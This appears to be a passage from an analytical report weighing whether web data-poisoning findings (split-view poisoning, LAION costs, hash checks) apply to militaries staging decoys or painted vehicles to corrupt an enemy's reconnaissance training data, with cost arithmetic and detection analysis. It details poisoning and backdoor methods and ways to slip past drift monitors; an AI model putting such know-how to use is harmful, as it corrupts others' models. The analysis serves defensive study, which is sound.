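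Graf and colleagues imagined an attacker whose position is more like an army's. That attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will copy, so they comment on a great many. An army could likewise stage many scenes and hope that the enemy keeps images of a few. But Graf and colleagues also assume that the attacker can run developers' published filters on a comment before posting it. Armies don't publish the checks they use on classified training images, so the depot's owner can't test a scene against them beforehand.

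The missing timetable matters less than the missing list, because painted roofs can wait for the camera.

### Old labels on new pictures

Split-view poisoning works because the caption stays the same while the image at the web address changes. The closest military equivalent would be a collector who labels a place once and then gives every later image of it the same label. This is an inference from how civilian researchers build satellite datasets, and there is no public information on whether any military service works this way.

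*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) presented fMoW, a dataset of over a million satellite images labelled by what a building or piece of land is used for. The dataset often includes several images of the same place. *Geography-Aware Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) found between one and 21 images of each place, taken two and a half to three years apart on average, which is long enough for a shipyard to close.

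*SatMAE* (2022) collected new images at fMoW's coordinates from another satellite, Sentinel-2, including some from dates that fMoW didn't cover. The new images presumably kept fMoW's categories. If so, any place whose use had changed in the meantime now has images with the wrong label. *SatMAE* left out places whose fMoW images all dated from before Sentinel-2, which limits how old a label could be.

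Label reuse would remove one of the depot owner's main handicaps, which is that the owner can't write labels and so is normally limited to clean-label poisoning. If the enemy listed the site as a civilian warehouse years ago and never checked it again, images of army trucks parked there today would enter the training set under a false label. The owner would still have to know or guess the old label, and couldn't look it up as anyone can in fMoW, because an army's list of sites is secret.

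Christie and colleagues avoided the problem in fMoW itself by annotating every image separately. Their categories include "false detection", which lets an annotator reject an image that doesn't show what it was supposed to. The xView team also labelled each image afresh, and old labels pose little risk to a collector who does this.

Military labels can go out of date. In February 2026, American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* put the dead at 165 or more, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) gave 123 in September. The building had once belonged to a naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016, Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school with a playground and brightly painted walls, and these changes were visible in commercial satellite images. According to a preliminary military inquiry, the US Defense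 Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base ten years later.

The case shows that a wrong label can stay in a targeting database for a decade even when the change is plainly visible. If someone had used the database to label training images, pictures of a playground would have been labeled as a naval base. Just Security warns that machine-learning systems trained on historical data can repeat old errors on a large scale. However, there is no evidence that anyone trained a model on this label, and no one was trying to deceive the Americans.

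### What a retained sample costs on the web

A price per planted sample is misleading if most of the samples never reach a model. A fairer measure is the cost per retained sample, meaning one that a model actually trains on:

cost per retained sample = total spending / (samples placed × chance of collection × chance of surviving curation)

Military analysts make similar calculations. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, works out the cost per target struck. About 90 per cent of Russia's Shahed drones failed to reach their targets, so each hit cost about as much as ten drones.

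In the cheapest web case, $60 a year would have bought control of about 40,800 images in LAION-400M. Someone who downloads the whole list without checking hashes will collect nearly all of them. Each retained image then costs the attacker about 0.15 cents if curation keeps them all, or 1.5 cents if it keeps one in ten. If the downloader checks hashes, no altered images get through at any price. These images are untargeted, since the attacker buys control of whichever are cheapest and has to accept their existing captions.

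Images with suitable captions cost more than untargeted ones. In the training experiment by Carlini and colleagues, each wrong label took 1,000 images, and a $1,000 budget for domains covered all ten labels. Each of the 10,000 images therefore cost at most 10 cents, which is up to about 70 times the price of an untargeted image. An attacker interested in only one label would pay at most a dollar per image.

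Removing duplicates would leave only one picture from each set of 1,000, or ten in all, so the attacker would have paid up to $100 for each.

Web attackers can also spread the expense over many victims. A purchased domain serves the same pictures to everyone who later downloads the dataset, whereas a painted truck is usually meant for one enemy.

### What a plywood howitzer might cost

According to BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*, a Ukrainian volunteer group makes flat-pack plywood copies of the M777 howitzer for $500 to $600 each. Suppose an army sets one up and hopes that the enemy will train a detector on pictures of it, labelled as a real gun. The price of $600 has a source. The other four numbers below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works:

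- The army spends another $1,400 on transport, props and a crew.
- The enemy takes 100 pictures that show the decoy.
- The enemy selects 1 per cent of those pictures for training.
- Half of the selected pictures survive curation with the wrong label.

($600 + $1,400) / (100 × 0.01 × 0.5) = $4,000 per retained picture

The next table changes one number at a time. The upper end of its price range also has a source. A Ukrainian air force spokesman, quoted in Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M*, said a more elaborate decoy that has a metal frame and an engine and can drive costs $10,000 to $25,000.

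| Number changed | Range tried | Cost per retained picture |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the decoy (sourced) | $500 to $25,000 | $3,800 to $52,800 |
| Other spending (assumed) | $0 to $20,000 | $1,200 to $41,200 |
| Pictures taken (assumed) | 1,000 to 10 | $400 to $40,000 |
| Chance of selection for training (assumed) | 10% to 0.01% | $400 to $400,000 |
| Chance of surviving curation (assumed) | 90% to 10% | $2,200 to $20,000 |

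The chance of selection affects the cost estimate most. A tenfold change in any of the last three numbers changes the cost tenfold, but this chance has the widest range because an outsider has almost no evidence for estimating it. Judging by Ukraine's figures, 10 per cent is probably generous. Its detector handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. If each stream lasted ten minutes and supplied one picture a second, that would be 60 million pictures a month, twelve times the 5 million frames in the whole training set.

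Even with the most favourable value in every row, a retained picture of the decoy costs about $5.60, nearly 4,000 times the price of an untargeted image in LAION-400M.

### Ten pictures of one decoy

The calculation counts every picture as a separate sample, which makes the army's task look easier than it is. Ten pictures of one plywood howitzer show the same barrel, the same flaws and nearly the same field. A model trained on them may learn to recognise that object in that place but learn little about howitzers in general.

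Survey statisticians have a rule for how much information related observations contain:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

n is the number of observations and r is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated observations to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten pictures count as 1.8 unrelated ones, and with 0.9 they count as 1.1. The rule gives an idea of how quickly repetition loses its value, though it is meant for estimating averages and doesn't describe how a neural network learns.

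Repetition worked for Carlini and colleagues, but they only needed the model to mislabel one exact picture. An army that wants a detector to react to a pattern on any truck, in any weather, would need pictures of many trucks in many places. It would have to pay for more trucks, because extra satellite passes over the same truck add little.

Pictures of the same decoy also tend to be kept or rejected together. Annotators may take 50 pictures of a decoy's field for their dataset, or none. An average of half a retained picture per decoy could therefore mean that 99 decoys in 100 have no pictures retained. Discovering a decoy can likewise invalidate all its pictures at once. One of the volunteers' decoy howitzers has reportedly spent more than a year at the front and survived at least 14 drone strikes. A collector could have hundreds of pictures of it by now, and could discard them all after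 one look close enough to show that it is plywood.

### Troops, secrecy and readiness

The $1,400 in the example stands for things that are hard to price. The BBC reports that a convincing gun position needs wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. Two American air defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how Ukrainian units imitate Patriot air defence systems. A team stays near the decoy to move the fake radar and launchers, and soldiers tend to it after a strike as if it were real. These soldiers are exposed to the next strike and unavailable for other work.

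Real units also have to cooperate with the deception. Ukraine's Patriot crews strictly limit their radio and radar emissions, which makes the decoys more believable. An army that kept its radars off just to poison a future training set would lose some of its radar coverage. Trucks that have to stand in neat rows whenever a satellite passes can't deliver supplies during those passes.

Secrecy also creates problems. If many soldiers know why they are painting roofs, one may talk, and the enemy can then throw out every picture of the depot. But limiting who knows can confuse the army's own side. A Ukrainian officer told the BBC about a visiting commander who saw decoy howitzers and demanded to know who had ordered artillery to the area. In the US Army, according to the Modern War Institute article, a Patriot battery in effect needs approval from a division or corps commander for a plan to use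 decoys, which takes time.

These concerns are familiar to deception planners. The U.S. Army's *Deception Evaluation Checklist*, from an older field manual, covers the personnel, equipment and time an operation used and whether its purpose leaked. But those planners could expect a result within the same battle, while poisoning might take effect only years later, if the enemy retrains its models at all.

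### Smaller datasets and decoys already in place

The high price is less of an obstacle because military datasets are much smaller than web datasets, so the same share of the data amounts to far fewer samples. In LAION-400M, 0.01 per cent is 40,800 images, but in Ukraine's 5 million frames it is only 500. At $4,000 each, 500 pictures would cost $2 million, which a state could easily afford. That is about half the top price Ukrinform gives for a single Russian Iskander missile.

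It is unclear whether 500 pictures would have any effect. The 0.01 per cent benchmark comes from experiments on unchecked web data. TNO's attack on vehicle detectors had little effect below 30 per cent, which here would mean 1.5 million frames and cost $6 billion at the same price. Nobody has tested a military dataset of this size, so the real requirement could be between these figures or outside them. The budget would determine whether the attack is feasible only if the requirement is close to 30 per cent.

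An army may not have to buy decoys to mislead an enemy's training. The BBC reports that Russia and Ukraine have used many thousands, and that decoys make up at least half of the deployed examples of some weapon types. Their owners have already paid for them to draw fire, so any effect on training costs nothing extra. If the enemy photographed real and fake weapons of such a type equally often and labelled them all as real, half of its training examples for that type would be wrong. This would match TNO's poisoning rates without anyone having planned an attack on training data.

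However, a decoy that works in battle may not work in a dataset. The officers at the Modern War Institute point out that a decoy succeeds once it has delayed an attack, even if the enemy later recognises it from video of the strike. In training data, later recognition ruins the effect and may reverse it. If the enemy's annotators find out that a gun was plywood, they can relabel its pictures as decoys, and the army that deployed it will have supplied examples that make the next detector better at telling decoys from real guns.

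Using real equipment avoids this danger because close inspection can't expose a real truck as a fake. The depot's owner already has the trucks and would pay only for paint and the soldiers' time. But an annotator would label the trucks correctly, so the owner would again face the difficulties of clean-label poisoning.

### Working without feedback

Carlini and colleagues could see in their server logs when people downloaded a dataset. A real attacker could have used such logs to drop domains that nobody visited and buy others.

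The depot's owner gets no comparable information, because a satellite sends no request before it takes a picture and the enemy doesn't announce which pictures it has kept. However long the army continues, it can only guess at the two chances in the cost formula, and it can't tell whether its spending has misled the enemy.

This also makes it hard to improve the attack. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear pattern in which patch sizes worked, and concluded that choosing the right settings would take trial and error, which an enemy presumably couldn't carry out.

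Battle does provide some feedback on whether decoys work. According to the Modern War Institute article, Russian officials claimed by May 2025 to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later in the year as many as five more. But Ukraine had received seven batteries by October and was still defending itself with Patriots. Some of the supposed kills were presumably decoys, although the officials may also have exaggerated. When Russia fires at a decoy or publishes video of the strike, Ukraine learns that the decoy passed for a real system, but not whether a person or a model made the mistake, or whether the pictures went into a training set. An army might learn more by capturing a drone with a working detector on board and testing it, but only about one version of one model.

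### Verdicts on access and cost

| Finding from the web | Does it apply to military collection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public list shows what users will download | Does not apply | Armies keep their choice of training images secret |
| Content can change after its label is fixed | Applies in part | It requires a collector who reuses a place's old label without checking new images |
| An attacker can predict when copying will happen | Does not apply | Satellite orbits don't reveal which images the enemy will keep, and a lasting scene needs no exact timing |
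| An attacker who can't tell what will be collected can compensate with volume | Applies | The same chances multiply in both cases, though the web's percentages don't carry over |
| Control of 0.01% of a dataset costs $60 a year | Does not apply | Even on very favourable assumptions, a decoy costs thousands of times more per retained image |
| Images with chosen captions cost at most 10 cents each | Does not apply | The depot's owner has no list of captions to choose from |
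| The attacker can afford enough samples | Applies in part | A state can pay for hundreds of images, but perhaps not for the share that TNO's attack needed |
| The attacker can see who takes the content | Does not apply | Enemy strikes show who believed a decoy, but not what a model trained on |

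## Which findings on detection apply to military collection

A collector that trains models on reconnaissance images has to recognise staged scenes among many ordinary ones. Most defences against web poisoning look for files that somebody has altered. If a depot's owner puts plywood howitzers beside the trucks, a check for alteration won't detect them, because the image file will contain exactly what the satellite recorded.

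### Intact files and truthful scenes

A hash helps detect poisoning on the web because the earlier version of a file is usually unaltered. But the decoy howitzers were already in place when the satellite took its first picture, so the collector has no earlier image of the site without them for comparison.

The web-text filters that Zhang and colleagues tested have a similar limit because they check form. A photograph of a plywood gun has the same form as a photograph of a real one, so checking form would not expose the decoy.

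Hashes still protect an army against anyone who breaks into its archive and edits the files. An army also loses fewer harmless pictures to hash checks than web users do, because it runs its own archive and every file should match its recorded hash.

The NSA also recommends a signed log of where each item came from and what happened to it. If a spy later reports that the howitzers are plywood, the collector could use the log to find every picture of them and every model trained on those pictures.

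### Unpredictable passes and holding periods

Copying Wikipedia articles in a random order would protect the dataset only because volunteers soon remove bad edits. Nobody removes decoy howitzers, so collecting at unpredictable times does little against them.

Random collection times would help against staged activity. If soldiers pose as a gun crew for two hours a day, timed to known satellite passes, a picture taken at a random time has a one-in-twelve chance of showing them. The collector can't vary a satellite's orbit much, but it can send drones at odd hours or choose at random which passes to keep for training. The battery's owner must then keep soldiers posing all day or accept pictures of an unattended battery, which might make an analyst suspicious.

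A holding period for reconnaissance images helps only if new evidence arrives before training, which sometimes happens. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) describes Russian aircraft painted on the ground at one base, which looked less convincing after real helicopters landed on them. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes a Patriot radar that Russian drones apparently destroyed in Ukraine. When Russian bloggers rewatched the video, they noticed wooden missiles, the wrong kind of generator and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck towards the wreck.

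But some errors take longer to discover than any practical delay would allow. The American pilot who bombed an empty barn in Kosovo learned of the mistake 11 years later. Delay also conflicts with the need to retrain quickly when an enemy changes how its vehicles look. As a compromise, a collector could train on new images at once and remove those that later evidence discredits, which requires a log like the one the NSA recommends.

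### Several sensors instead of several websites

A military collector can compare photographs, heat images and radar images of the same place, much as a dataset's builders can check whether many websites agree. Agreement among the images is less reassuring than agreement among independent websites, because one army controls everything the sensors observe. But the sensors respond to different physical properties, so an object that looks right in a photograph may look wrong in a radar image.

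The aircraft that Russia painted on its airfields are easy to tell from real ones with radar, presumably because paint has no height and reflects radar much as the ground does. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* argues that good commercial satellite photographs are enough to tell them apart and that radar would confirm it. Valery Romanenko, a Ukrainian aviation expert whose views the Kyiv Post reported, thought the difference hard to see in satellite photographs but said that allied radar over the Black Sea could detect it.

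In June 2026, the Danish armed forces tested decoys that were harder to tell from real equipment, including metal ones built to imitate its radar reflections. ICEYE reports in *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* that its radar satellites could distinguish targets from decoys. It credits sharp images, repeated passes from different angles and trained recognition software. ICEYE, which sells these images, gives no detection rates, so its account doesn't show how often the metal decoys succeeded. The trial also gave the Danish forces data for improving their own concealment.

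Decoys on the market differ in how many sensors they can deceive. Janes' *IDEF 2023* describes inflatables from the Turkish company TDU that have low heat and radar signatures, so a second sensor should expose them. Army Recognition's *Czech-made M270 MLRS Inflatable Decoy from Inflatech Tricks Russian Strike Forces* reports that the Czech company Inflatech advertises decoys that have built-in heating and a radar signature, and that crews can set them up in 90 seconds.

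The same company's figures suggest that the imitation is much coarser for some sensors than for others. Fiorenza (2023) reported that the company's inflatable Leopard tank has a "granularity" of 0.2 metres for optical sensors, 0.6 metres for thermal and 4 metres for electronic. If these numbers describe the smallest detail that the decoy reproduces, a tank about eight metres long would have only two distinct parts on radar. A radar that resolves finer detail might then reveal the fake. An independent test could give different figures from the maker's.

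Finabel (2025), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, advises that a convincing decoy must copy visual, heat, electromagnetic and radar signatures, and that its makers must balance this against cost. Checking with several sensors therefore makes a convincing decoy more expensive, even when it doesn't expose the decoy.

If a decoy passes every check, the collector may be more confident in the wrong label than if it had only a photograph. The US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) calls this Jones' dilemma, after a British wartime scientist. Deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information, but it becomes more believable as the deceiver manipulates more of those channels.

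*Agent-OBJ* (2026) notes that software that merges data from several sensors before making a decision is generally harder to fool than a single sensor, but that a change aimed at one sensor can still upset the combined result. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object that driving systems missed even though they combined a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A later study attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. In *CDUPatch* (2025), one patch on a car misled both visible-light and infrared detectors on a drone, within limits of distance and angle. All these tests involved trained models and fairly short distances. They suggest that a collector should also label each sensor's images separately and look for disagreements, since merging the images first could hide them.

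None of this helps much if the objects are real. If the depot's owner paints a pattern on the roofs of real trucks, radar and heat images will confirm that the vehicles are trucks, and the annotator's label will be correct. Hershkovitz warns that screening tools struggle with poisoned samples designed to look valid, and these images would actually be valid. The NSA recommends combining the votes of several different models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. That could work here if one model was trained on photographs and another on radar, which may not show the paint, but models trained on the same photographs could all learn the same backdoor.

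### Fine patterns and broad stripes

The depot's owner can't edit a satellite's image file the way artists edit their own files. Liezenga and colleagues consider invisible pixel noise unrealistic against armed forces, which protect their cameras and data. The owner would have to paint or print the pattern on a vehicle, and distance would blur it in the image.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for how much detail disappears:

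pattern cells per image pixel = (cells across the pattern × ground width of one pixel) / width of the pattern

The pattern was 256 cells wide on a two-metre panel, and each pixel in the images covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. Each pixel therefore spanned about seven cells in each direction and recorded only their average. At xView's 30 centimetres per pixel, each pixel would span about 38 cells in each direction and merge nearly 1,500 cells into a single colour. The whole panel would be less than seven pixels wide.

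The researchers designed their pattern to make models overlook a vehicle seen from above. In simulation, its success rate against a model that labels every pixel fell from 69.1 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. The pattern never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Against four object detectors, it did at most 2.6 percentage points better than a control decal of the same size. The researchers then printed the pattern, stuck it on two model cars and took 24 pairs of photographs. They detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate they had found in simulation.

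Woo and Lee (2026) had more success with real cars in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They put printed sheets about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs and filmed from a height of about 40 metres. The detector's confidence that a vehicle was present fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. Results from a drone at about 60 metres were less consistent, and in one condition the confidence fell only to 75 per cent of normal.

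Strips on the ground around the car worked best in digital tests, cutting the detector's confidence by 85.5 per cent, but outdoors they did worse than the roof sheets. The researchers designed the patterns with full access to the detector, which an enemy would not allow. In a satellite image at xView's resolution, one of the roof sheets would cover about four pixels by three.

Other designs cover the whole vehicle to work from many directions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested several in simulation, but only from 5 to 15 metres away.

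All these experiments studied evasion. Poisoning can work with a simpler pattern, because the model can learn to respond to any mark that reliably appears in its training images. A broad stripe across a truck roof might therefore work as a trigger at distances where an elaborate pattern fails. But annotators and analysts can also see a broad stripe, and a mark fine enough to escape their notice would be too fine for the satellite to record. An artist, by contrast, can make changes to an image that reach the model without anyone noticing them.

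Civilian detection results may not apply to military collection. LightShed detected nearly all the images altered with Nightshade because it had learned the fine patterns that the tool leaves in a file, and a satellite image of a painted roof contains no such patterns. On xView satellite images, AutoDetect did little better than guessing at detecting pasted squares about the size of a truck roof.

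### A thousand staged images in a million

Suppose a collection contains a million images, of which 1,000 show staged scenes, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the staged images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. These rates are only an illustration, because nobody has measured such a detector on staged military scenes.

staged images flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

ordinary images flagged = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

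share of flagged images that are staged = 950 / (950 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%

The detector flags 50,900 images, more than 98 per cent of which are harmless, so an analyst who checked one would almost always find nothing wrong.

Discarding everything the detector flags would remove about 5 per cent of the collection and leave 50 staged images, or 0.005 per cent of what remains. But Liezenga and colleagues point out that the objects military models are meant to detect are often rare too, so an anomaly detector may flag real targets.

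Analysts could also look at all the flagged images. At a minute each, this would take ten people about two working weeks, which is feasible for an important dataset. The bigger obstacle is that they may not be able to tell plywood from steel by looking at a satellite picture for a minute.

A better use of the flags is to decide where to apply another sensor. If each further check has the same error rates and errs independently of the others, accuracy improves quickly.

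| Checks that flag the image | Staged images | Ordinary images | Share staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Two | about 903 | about 2,498 | 27% |
| Three | about 857 | about 125 | 87% |

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the checks are independent. A decoy built to deceive cameras, heat sensors and radar together would pass all three, while a harmless but odd-looking object might fail them all.

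Grouping the images by place would help too. If the million images showed 20,000 places 50 times each, and the staged ones came from only 20 of those places, the detector would flag 47 or 48 of the 50 images at a typical staged site but only two or three at an ordinary one. Analysts could start with the few places that have many flags. They would still have to investigate each one, because an unusual but genuine site might have as many flags as a staged one. The collector could also limit how many images it takes from any one place, which would reduce the influence of a staged site nobody has discovered.

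### Gradual change and patient adversaries

The NSA advises that gradual change is probably natural drift and abrupt change is probably an attack, because computer intruders often try to alter a model's performance quickly and significantly. This reasoning may not apply to an army that stages scenes for years, since it has no need to act quickly.

Suppose the share of trucks with painted roofs at the depot rises from zero by one percentage point a month, reaching 60 per cent after five years. A monitor that raises an alarm when the share changes by more than five points would never do so if it compared each month only with the one before, but it would in the sixth month if it compared each month with a fixed set of images from the beginning. The collector should therefore keep its old images and compare new ones with them as well as with last month's.

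Analysts would learn from the alarm that the roofs had changed, but not why, and armies repaint vehicles for ordinary reasons. Analysts might learn more by comparing the depot with places the owner doesn't expect anyone to watch. If the pattern appears only where satellites regularly pass, it is more likely to be meant to mislead.

People are also poor at noticing slow or repeated change, according to the US Army's deception manuals. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest while German transmitters jammed British radar. The Germans had jammed it at the same time every day beforehand, and the British operators had come to blame the interference on the atmosphere. Before attacking Israel in 1973, Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times without going to war.

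The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, an older manual, cites a CIA analysis of historical cases. Deceptions that included false alarms achieved surprise 92 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that didn't. These figures may exaggerate the effect, because historians are more likely to record deceptions that worked. The cases also involved commanders who were expecting an attack. A trained model has no expectations of that kind, but the people who decide whether its new errors are natural do, and they may stop noticing an oddity they see every day.

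The rule also fails in the other direction, because natural drift can be sudden. The guidance's own examples of such drift include a data supplier changing from miles to kilometres and a new type of malware appearing, and both could happen overnight. Reconnaissance images can change just as suddenly when snow falls, a new sensor enters service or an army receives new vehicles.

Mistaking staging for drift could make the damage worse. The NSA suggests regular retraining on the latest data as one remedy for drift. If some of that data comes from staged scenes, each retraining teaches the model more of what the depot's owner wants it to learn.

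A patient adversary also faces risks. Each additional year gives the collector more chances to discover the staging, and the collector may stop using old images or replace the model before the trigger is useful. Even so, the collector should not be reassured because a change at an adversary's depot is gradual.

### The military defender's position

Military datasets can be small enough for people to examine, as xView was. A military collector also knows its sensors, whereas a web developer rarely knows which camera took a picture. The collector can therefore work out how a steel gun should look at a given angle and compare that with the image.

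The collector can also return to the depot. A second visit can reveal that a gun has left no tracks or that a truck never moves. But experienced deceivers, such as Ukraine's Patriot decoy crews, prepare for this. One maker of inflatable vehicles told Forces News that moving them to new positions makes them more realistic. The inflatables also contain a heat source. Return visits therefore work best against neglected decoys, or when the collector watches long enough to see a crew setting one up.

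Other intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a prisoner's statement, may reveal that a battery is fake when images can't. Developers of web-scraped datasets have no comparable way to check billions of pictures from strangers.

Secrecy usually prevents an army from having a crowd of outsiders review its data, and it can also keep allies from checking each other's. The Russian bloggers could examine the Patriot video only because state media had published it. Wartime images may also be poor. The Modern War Institute reports that jamming and air defences have pushed both sides in Ukraine towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, which makes even a moderately good decoy hard to recognise.

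Clean reference images are also scarce. Liezenga and colleagues note that many methods of detecting patches need examples that the defender knows are clean. An army can get such examples by photographing its own vehicles and captured enemy ones from above, but it can't do this for a new enemy weapon that it has seen only where the enemy chose to display it.

The army's advantages therefore help most in detecting fake objects. When real vehicles carry a planted pattern, the army's best chance of detecting the deception is that an analyst will ask why someone painted the pattern on them.

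### Verdicts on detection

| Finding from civilian work | Does it apply to military collection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes expose changes made after a file was recorded | Applies | They protect the archive, but a staged scene passes |
| Random copying times make an attacker's task harder | Applies in part | They work against brief performances, not lasting scenes |
| A holding period lets reviewers remove bad material | Applies in part | It helps only if new evidence arrives during the delay |
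| Agreement among many sources makes data more trustworthy | Applies in part | Several sensors can expose fake objects, but they also confirm that marked real vehicles are genuine |
| A filter trained on the attacker's tool finds nearly every altered picture | Does not apply | The fine changes it looks for would not survive the distance, and an army can keep its method secret |
| Software can find pasted patches before training | Unproven | Nobody has tested it on physical patches in reconnaissance images, where a truck roof may be too small |
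| False alarms outnumber real finds when poisoned samples are rare | Applies | The arithmetic is the same, though an army can group images by place and check them with other sensors |
| Gradual change suggests drift, and abrupt change suggests attack | Does not apply | A patient adversary can stage changes slowly, and honest changes can be sudden |
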